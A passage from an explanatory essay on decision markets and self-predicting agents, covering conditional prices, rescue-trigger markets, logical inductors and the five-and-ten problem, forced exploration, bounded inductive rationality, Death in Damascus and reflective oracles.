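Dynomight also proves that changing the payouts can't solve the problem as long as traders get refunds whenever the price closes below some level. Two traders who agree about everything that happens when bets count, but disagree about what would happen otherwise, would bid the same amount even though their overall estimates differ. This result is close to Chen and colleagues' proof that every option needs some chance of being chosen, and randomizing the choice gets around both. Dynomight accepts that such solutions exist but warns that they all have drawbacks.

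Hanson proposes a less harmful way to randomize, which is to reject at random about 5 percent of the proposals the market has accepted. Cancelling a good change is usually not as bad as adopting a bad one. But a reader points out that the contracts would have to depend specifically on random rejection. If the market accepts half of all proposals, only one rejection in 21 is random, so a contract that covers every rejection would mostly reflect proposals the market turned down.

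Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* suggests a solution for elections that doesn't need randomness. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that someone strikes oil before the vote. Without oil, the economy would grow 5 percent under the Democrats and 2 percent under the Republicans, and each party would have an even chance of winning. With oil, it would grow 10 percent under the Democrats and 7 percent under the Republicans, and the Republicans would win nine times in ten. Growth is three points higher under the Democrats either way. But a Republican victory is evidence of oil, so the conditional prices are 5.3 percent for the Democrats and 3.9 percent for the Republicans, a difference of only 1.4 points.

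The proposal adds contracts that pay according to these conditional prices on the day before the election, whoever wins. By then, everyone knows whether there is oil. The expected prices are 6.25 and 3.25 percent, and the difference of three points is correct. The post acknowledges that voters may still know things about the economy that traders don't.

These contracts also settle on a price, so traders have a reason to manipulate it. If someone has struck oil, the Democrats have only a 10 percent chance of winning, so on the last day a trader can distort the price conditional on a Democratic win and get a refund nine times out of ten.

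There is little experimental evidence on how well decision markets choose. The Manifold newsletter describes a best-of-seven match of rock, paper, scissors in which a decision market chose the moves against a user called Tumbles. The market won 4–3, but random moves would have won the match half the time.

### Prices that trigger a rescue

An ordinary price can determine an action too. Suppose an authority rescues a bank whenever the market price implies at least a 50 percent chance that the bank will fail, and a rescued bank fails only 5 percent of the time. Let d be the chance of failure without a rescue. Then the response function f(p) equals d when p is below 0.5, and 0.05 otherwise.

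If d is 0.3, a price of 0.3 is self-consistent. If d is 0.8, no price is self-consistent, because the chance of failure drops from 0.8 to 0.05 at the threshold. The same problem arises with the claim that is true only if its own price is low. If the market priced a series of similar banks, and traders' orders had to vary continuously with the price, the price would settle near 0.5 whether d was 0.6 or 0.95. Someone reading the price could then tell that a bank was in trouble, but not how high d was.

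The authority can restore a self-consistent price by responding gradually. Suppose its probability of stepping in rises linearly from 0 at a price of 0.4 to 1 at a price of 0.6. Then f is continuous and never increases, so each level of danger has exactly one self-consistent price.

| Chance of failure without a rescue | Self-consistent price | Chance of a rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.453 | 27% |
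| 0.80 | 0.484 | 42% |
| 1.00 | 0.504 | 52% |

Someone who knows the rule can work out the danger from the price, although the prices for a wide range of danger levels now differ by only about five cents. The harder problem is that the authority can do this calculation too. Once it sees that the danger is 80 percent, it will want to rescue the bank for certain. If traders expect that, the price falls and no longer reveals the danger.

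Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford studied a similar problem in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997). Suppose inflation will be 5 percent if the central bank does nothing, and the target is 2 percent. The bank sees only private forecasts. For each point by which the forecast exceeds the target, the bank tightens policy enough to lower inflation by k points. An accurate forecast F satisfies F = 5 − k(F − 2), so F = 2 + 3/(k + 1). With k = 2, the forecast and actual inflation are both 3 percent. With k = 29, they are both 2.1 percent, but an error of a tenth of a point in the published forecast changes inflation by 2.9 points.

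To hit the target exactly, the bank would have to respond correctly to a forecast that was always 2 percent and so contained no useful information. Bernanke and Woodford show that when a bank strictly targets forecasts, there is usually no consistent forecast, and that other forecast-based rules can allow many. They conclude that a central bank can learn from private forecasts but also needs its own model of the economy.

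Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Simpson Prescott reached a similar conclusion about share prices in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010). Suppose a rescue adds $20 to the value of a bank's shares, and the authority wants to rescue only banks whose shares would otherwise be worth less than $50. If traders expect it to do so, a share price of $60 could mean that the shares would be worth $60 without a rescue, or that they would be worth $40 and traders expect a rescue. An authority that sees only the price can't act correctly in both cases.

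The authority's own information can settle the question. If its inspectors can estimate the bank's value to within $9, they can tell $40 from $60, and the share price then gives them the exact figure. If they can be wrong by $15, an estimate of $50 could mean either value. Bond and colleagues show that an authority's own information and market prices are complements, so prices can't simply replace inspectors.

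A second contract, which pays $1 if the authority steps in, would also separate the two cases. With the shares at $60, a high price for this contract would point to the $40 bank and a low price to the $60 bank. Traders couldn't profit by misleading the authority with two wrong prices. If they expected a rescue of the $60 bank, its shares would cost $80. The authority would subtract the $20, see that the bank was healthy, and leave it alone, so the traders would lose money.

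The authority could also use a conditional contract to ask how likely the bank is to fail without a rescue. That chance doesn't depend on the price, so a consistent price always exists. But if the authority rescues every endangered bank, it will refund all the bets on those banks. To give traders a reason to be accurate, it would have to leave some of them without help. If it did so one time in twenty for banks with an 80 percent chance of failing without a rescue, their average chance of failure would rise from 5 percent to almost 9 percent.

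## An agent that bets on its own decision

A single embedded agent can choose its actions using an internal market on what it will do and what will follow. It uses the market's conditional prices to find the expected result of each possible action, then takes the action with the best expected result. As in a decision market, traders get a refund on bets about an action's result if the agent doesn't take that action. Traders also bet on which action the agent will choose, so the agent's decision and the market's prices depend on each other.

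### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The wiki article *5-and-10* describes how the agent could reason its way to the wrong choice. The agent supposes that it takes $5. It knows that it always takes whatever pays more, so it concludes that taking $5 pays more than taking $10, and it takes $5. In classical logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so if the agent takes $5, the statement "if I take $10, I get nothing" is true. An agent that acts on this statement takes $5, so it never tests the statement.

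*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that an agent can repeat this mistake every day even if it uses a logical inductor, a market that learns from experience. Let the utility of $5 be 0.5 and the utility of $10 be 1. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth and uses it to hold the expected utility of taking $5 at 0.5 and that of taking $10 near 0. The agent then takes $5. The trader's bets about $5 are accurate and its bets about $10 don't count, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

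Once traders expect the agent to take $5, the distortion also costs very little, because a conditional price is a ratio of two ordinary prices. Suppose a share in "the agent takes $10" costs a tenth of a cent, and a share in "the agent takes $10 and receives $10" costs a hundredth of that. The implied chance of receiving $10 after taking it is then 1 percent. The two shares should cost the same, so an error of less than a tenth of a cent in the second price has lowered the conditional price from 100 percent to 1 percent.

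In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat notes that this example is easy to repair. The agent's utility depends by definition on the amount it takes, so a market that kept its prices logically consistent and gave probability 1 to everything already proved would get the answer right. The example stands for harder decisions, in which nobody can prove what an action would lead to and the agent has to generalize from experience. Eisenstat also describes the wealthy trader as a kind of worst-case analysis, which researchers use because the actual behaviour of logical inductors is hard to work out.

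### Forced exploration

The usual remedy is to make the agent try every action occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action whose market probability is below some small threshold, such as 1 percent. As long as the agent prefers $5, it takes $10 exactly when "the agent takes $10" costs less than a cent. That sentence is then the low-price claim with a threshold of 0.01, so the agent takes $10 on roughly one day in a hundred, and no efficient trader can predict which days. The wealthy trader's bets about $10 now take effect on those days, and it loses money. The agent learns that $10 is better and takes it on almost all days.

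Eisenstat points out that the trader loses money only if the agent actually takes $10, not if the market merely expects that it might.

After it has learned the answer, the agent still takes $5 about one day in a hundred, which costs it an average of five cents a day. The loss could be much larger with other choices. At the same rate, a delivery robot that considered each morning whether to drive into a river would do so three or four times a year.

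An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploring if its reward depends on a prediction of its action. Suppose the agent receives the amount it takes plus $100 times the market's price for "the agent takes $5".

| Market's price for "the agent takes $5" | Reward for taking $5 | Reward for taking $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $104 | $109 |
| 0.01 | $6 | $11 |

At either price, taking $10 pays $5 more than taking $5. An agent that usually takes $5 discovers this when it explores, and switches to taking $10. The market then comes to predict that choice, and the agent ends up with about $11 a day when it could have had about $104. The agent never sees the benefit of being predictable, because the market can't predict when it will explore.

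This is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor rewards people it expects to turn down a small sure gain. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, supports taking $10 because the price is already fixed when the agent acts. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what the agent would expect to happen if it learned that it had taken that action. An agent that could choose its habit in advance would choose to take $5.

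The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Garrabrant considers an agent that plays against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. The opponent fails to predict the agent's exploratory defections, so the agent gains from them. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect defection.

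A stronger predictor that could foresee the exploration would correct this. Exploring by taking $5 would then earn $105, while exploring by taking $10 would earn only $10. But Garrabrant shows that a new problem arises when the agent knows something the predictor doesn't. Suppose the agent sees a coin toss before choosing. After heads, it gets an extra $100 if the predictor thinks it would have taken $5 after tails. Taking $5 after tails and $10 after heads would earn an average of $57.50. But after tails the agent gains nothing by taking $5, and after heads it can't change what it would have done after tails. It learns to take $10 both times and earns $10. Before the toss, it would have wanted to commit to taking $5 after tails and $10 after heads.

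### Hypotheses that pay for control

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, don't use prices for untaken actions. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward, which is between 0 and 1. It then receives that option's reward, and the theory doesn't define what rewards the other options would have given.

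The agent considers a set of hypotheses, such as all the programs that run within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational, by their criterion, if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher than its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. The hypothesis's record is the sum of reward minus promise over these tests, and in the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record must fall without limit.

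So the agent can keep turning down a better offer only if it has growing evidence that the offer is false.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. The winning bid is the agent's estimate of that reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance in each round, so even one with little wealth can eventually afford to win.

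Suppose three hypotheses compete over whether the agent takes the $5 or the $10. Five recommends $5, promises 0.5 and is very rich. Boaster also recommends $5, but promises 0.9 and starts with wealth of 0.8. Ten recommends $10, promises 1 and starts with wealth of 0.35. The allowance is 0.1 for these few rounds.

| Round | Five's bid | Boaster's bid | Ten's bid | Agent takes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
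| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.35 | $5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 | $5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | $5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | $10 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.00 | $10 | 1 |

Boaster loses 0.3 in the first round and 0.1 in each of the next two, which uses up its allowance. Ten wins in round 4, pays 0.65 and receives 1. It can then afford to bid 1 every time and stays in control.

Five can't use its wealth to bet that $10 is worthless. It can keep Ten from being tested only by outbidding Ten, and it loses money on every bid above 0.5. A hypothesis with 100 units of wealth that promised 1 for taking $5 could keep bidding for about 200 rounds before its wealth ran out.

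In the full construction, the allowances shrink over time. For example, the ith hypothesis might get 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance still grows without limit, but all the hypotheses together receive only about 12.3 in the first 1,000 rounds. The agent's total estimates can exceed its total rewards by at most that amount, an average of about 0.012 per round.

The criterion alone solves the five-and-ten problem. Taking $10 always yields the reward that Ten promises, so Ten's record never falls below zero, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate is always 1, and the agent can avoid overestimating only by taking $10 almost every time. More generally, if a fast program can identify an option that always yields at least some known amount, the agent's average reward will be at least that amount in the long run. A similar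 theorem covers options whose rewards look random to anyone with the agent's computing power. For example, the agent learns to value a bet on a distant binary digit of π at 0.5.

The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Otherwise, one hypothesis could compute what the agent was about to do, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent could never test this hypothesis, because testing it would mean following its recommendation.

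The auction reduces the average loss from exploration but doesn't make exploration safe. If some hypothesis keeps predicting a large reward for driving into the river, the robot has to keep testing it, though less and less often. The theory limits the damage by assuming that no single decision can reduce the reward by more than 1.

### What such agents do in games

Two of these agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. A player who always defects gets at least 1/3. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed choice. They also prove that neither agent will average less than this guaranteed amount in the long run if each considers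 at least the simplest hypotheses.

The proof shows how cooperation can survive testing. Suppose both agents always estimate their reward at 0.5 and cooperate in nine rounds out of ten. In each of the remaining rounds, one of them tests an action while the other defects. Testing defection yields a reward of 1/3 and testing cooperation yields 0, so every hypothesis that predicts more than 0.5 accumulates a record of overestimating. The agents' average reward is at least 0.6, so they don't overestimate.

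This works because each agent knows when the other is testing, which requires a shared source of random numbers. Garrabrant's imitating opponent couldn't foresee the exploration, so cooperation broke down. The theorem also allows the agents to defect almost all the time. As with a claim that comes true if its price is high, the criterion permits several outcomes and doesn't determine which one occurs. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies of such agents' actions converge to a Nash equilibrium.

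### When the best act is the one not predicted

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider an offer that no perfectly informed, deterministic agent can handle. The safe option pays 0.5. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program, when run on this decision, would choose the safe option, and otherwise pays nothing. If the agent knew which option it would choose, it would prefer the other one.

An agent that satisfies the criterion learns to take the safe option, because it gets nothing each time it tries the risky one. The risky option would have yielded a reward of 1 whenever the agent declined it, but the agent can never collect this reward, so it doesn't count in the theory.

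Randomizing would do slightly better if the program that settles the offer made its own independent random choice. Suppose the agent takes the risky option with probability q. Its average reward is

0.5(1 − q) + q(1 − q).

At q = 0.5, both options pay 0.5 on average, so the agent has no reason to change its mind. The best choice is q = 0.25, which earns 0.5625 on average. But the risky option then pays 0.75 on average, so an agent that took its own probability as fixed would switch to it. A self-consistent mixture removes the contradiction but doesn't necessarily earn the most.

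A well-known story has the same structure. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) retells it from a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death is waiting. Death goes to the city named in his appointment book, which was based on a reliable prediction, made weeks earlier, of where the man would be. If the man expects to go to Aleppo, he should think the book names Aleppo, so he should stay in Damascus. But if he expects to stay, he should think it names Damascus, so he should go.

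Let p be the internal market's price for "I will go to Aleppo", and suppose the book names Aleppo with the same probability. The man goes if p is below 0.5 and stays if it is above, so the sentence is another version of the low-price claim. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* describes the resulting endless loop and the standard reply, which is to let the man choose at random. At p = 0.5 the two cities look equally dangerous, so he is willing to toss a fair coin, and doing so makes the price accurate. An agent can therefore supply the coin toss that Kakutani's theorem needed at the threshold, which a sentence of arithmetic cannot do.

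The right mixture depends on how much the man values survival and how much he dislikes the journey. Suppose survival is worth 100 to him and the journey is worth −10. If p is the probability that he goes to Aleppo, going is worth 100(1 − p) − 10 and staying is worth 100p. These are equal at p = 0.45, so he should go with a probability of 45 percent.

He could also reach this point by gradual deliberation. In the model that Armendt uses, the man repeatedly raises the probability of whichever act currently looks better. If he adjusts continuously, he settles where the two acts look equally good, but with large steps he may overshoot and go back and forth, much as market prices can.

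Whether randomizing helps depends on what Death can predict. Armendt mentions a version in which Death notices that the man is using a coin and comes to find him wherever he is. He also warns against solving a problem by adding options to it. The blog post *Dicing with death* discusses a case by the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which Death can't predict a coin toss but can predict whatever breaks the tie in the man's mind. If the coin is for sale at a small price, half of the people who buy it survive, and almost nobody else does. An undecided man would still see the coin as a waste of money, because each city already seems to offer him an even chance of survival. His indecision helps him only if the tie-breaker is as unpredictable as he believes.

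A self-consistent mixture can also look unreasonable. Armendt discusses a case by Andy Egan in which Mary is thinking about shooting her rival. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10, and not shooting 0. Most people who decide to shoot have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. If she expects not to shoot, she probably doesn't have the lesion, so shooting looks good. Once she expects to shoot, it looks bad. If her estimated chance of a hit is 0.8 − 0.5s, where s is her probability of shooting, the two options have equal expected value at s = 0.6.

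Egan argues that shooting is plainly irrational and that causal decision theory is wrong to recommend it. Armendt replies that the theory recommends shooting only given beliefs that Mary gives up as soon as she considers the recommendation. This answers the charge that she would knowingly choose the worse act. But at the point of balance the theory is indifferent, so it still permits her to shoot, which will not satisfy someone who shares Egan's intuition. *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents this kind of instability as a reason to replace both causal and evidential decision theory.

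### Reflective oracles

Two agents that predict each other face the same loop. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player is a program that runs the other's program to predict its choice, neither program ever finishes.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gives such programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can always answer. A question consists of a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a rational number p. M may use random numbers and consult the oracle itself.

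- If M outputs 1 with a probability above p, the oracle answers 1.
- If the probability is below p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities.

A program can ask an oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1. So the probability must be exactly one half, and the oracle must answer yes half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle answers all such questions consistently.

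An agent with two possible actions needs to ask only one question. It describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2,

where u₁ and u₀ are the expected utilities of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. It asks whether this probability is above one half, which amounts to asking whether action 1 is better, and it does what the oracle answers.

In Matching Pennies, let g and h be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player's question amounts to whether h is above one half, and the second player's to whether 1 − g is. If h were above one half, the first player would always choose heads, and the second would then always choose tails, so h would be 0. If h were below one half, h would be 1 by the same reasoning. Only g = h = 1/2 is consistent. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any game of this kind, the oracle answers the players'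 questions correctly if and only if the players are in a Nash equilibrium.

The oracle resembles a market maker that can choose among the orders a trader will accept at a threshold. Both adjust what happens exactly at the threshold to make everything consistent. Unlike a market, a reflective oracle has no traders and no wealth to gain or lose, and its answers are right from the start instead of improving with experience.

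The oracle also helps the agents coordinate. Suppose two drivers each have to choose a side of the road. Both driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is both driving on the right. Every equilibrium has an oracle that leads to it, so the drivers avoid a crash only because they consult the same oracle. Real agents would need another way to agree on a side.

### Learning to predict other predictors

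Agents that don't know one another's strategies have to learn them. A Bayesian agent begins with probabilities for a set of possible strategies, and it can count on learning what the others do only if it gave their actual strategies a nonzero initial probability. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to meet because the set has to include the other agents' best replies to their own beliefs.

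A small set of strategies can satisfy it in a single game. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma forever, and each strategy in the set cooperates until a chosen round or until someone defects, then defects forever. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, one of them is a best reply.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) presents a far larger set. It contains every strategy that a program with a reflective oracle can compute, including all ordinary computable strategies and the best replies to reasonable beliefs about the set. Bayesian players with such beliefs converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium when they repeatedly play a game they know.

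They also cover players who don't know which game they are playing. These players use Thompson sampling, which means picking one hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting for a while as if it were true. This makes them explore, because they sometimes act on hypotheses they consider unlikely. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within a given margin of a best reply approaches 1, however small the margin.

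The strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge to the right answer but can't determine how close each one is. This improves on the original proof that reflective oracles exist, which gave no such method. Limit-computability is still a weaker guarantee than a logical inductor's, because the inductor's market maker always finishes computing each day's prices, though it may take a long time.

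*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies reflective oracles to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, so the agent's own actions can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

Suppose such an agent plays the earlier prisoner's dilemma against a near copy and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the copy will make the same choice. Cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the agent cooperates. With these payoffs, it cooperates whenever it thinks the chance of a matching choice is above 75 percent. An agent that treated the copy's choice as independent of its own would defect.

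Meulemans and colleagues prove that if these agents' beliefs have a grain of truth, the agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is approximately the best one according to its own beliefs about the universe and itself. They then construct agents that meet the grain-of-truth condition and give more probability to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so these agents expect from the beginning that others are somewhat similar to them.

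These agents aren't markets either. The theorem doesn't remove the five-and-ten problem, because accurate predictions of what happens don't guarantee accurate beliefs about actions the agent never takes. An agent that is sure taking the $10 would bring disaster can correctly predict, every day, that it will take $5 and receive $5. Its strategy is also the best one according to its beliefs.

### Pricing actions the agent doesn't take

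An agent could avoid some exploration if it had another way to check claims about actions it doesn't take. One idea is to accept that an action would lead to a result if there is a short proof of the result from the assumption that the agent takes the action.

A post titled *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* shows how this can go wrong. An agent chooses between two actions. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so pays 10. There is no such proof, so the agent takes action 2. Since arithmetic is consistent, it seems that action 1 would have paid 10. But Peano arithmetic proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0:

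1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 pays 10.
2. Peano arithmetic can check that proof, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1, and therefore that the agent gets 10.
3. The agent gets 10 only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, it is then inconsistent, and action 1 pays 0.

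The first step works backwards from the action to what must have caused it. To find an action's effects, one wants to change the action and leave its causes alone.

Some researchers have tried to change the market instead. *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* gives each trader a possible action as an input and keeps separate beliefs for each action. Another proposal, counterfactual induction, exists only as a mathematical sketch. Its market posts a price for every pair of an assumption and a claim, even if the assumption is false. Proof lengths limit what a share can be worth. Roughly, the value of a claim under an assumption is at most

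(length of the shortest contradiction from the assumption and the claim together) / (length of the shortest contradiction from the assumption alone).

Suppose the agent takes $5, and proving this requires retracing its whole computation in 10,000 symbols. The assumption "the agent takes $10" then leads to a contradiction after 10,000 symbols. Adding the claim "the agent receives nothing" leads to a contradiction within 100 symbols, because the agent receives whatever it takes. The claim is therefore worth at most 1 percent. A trader who paid more for it would lose money even though the agent never took $10, so the wealthy trader's trick would fail even without exploration.

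The sketch adds further conditions. For instance, the values of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, and logically equivalent claims must have the same value. The market maker again uses Kakutani's theorem to find prices at which the traders can't profit. But the argument relies on a conjecture, not proved in the sketch, that some set of values meets all the conditions at once.

The prices it finds are also not ordinary probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen, and the conditions allow every group of one, two or three events to be priced at 50 cents. Each event belongs to three of the four groups of three, so under ordinary probabilities the prices of those four groups would add up to $3. Here they add up to only $2, so a trader could buy one share in each and gain a dollar. The market has to let "A or B" cost less than A and B bought separately, even when A and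 B can't both happen.

Counterfactual induction also gives the wrong answer for the agent whose reward depends on the consistency of arithmetic. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't refute the assumption that the agent takes action 1. It can refute that assumption combined with the claim that the agent gets 10. The assumption alone leads to no contradiction, while the combination leads to one in a proof of finite length, so the value of the claim is zero. The market would learn to predict no reward for action 1, and the agent would have no reason to try it.
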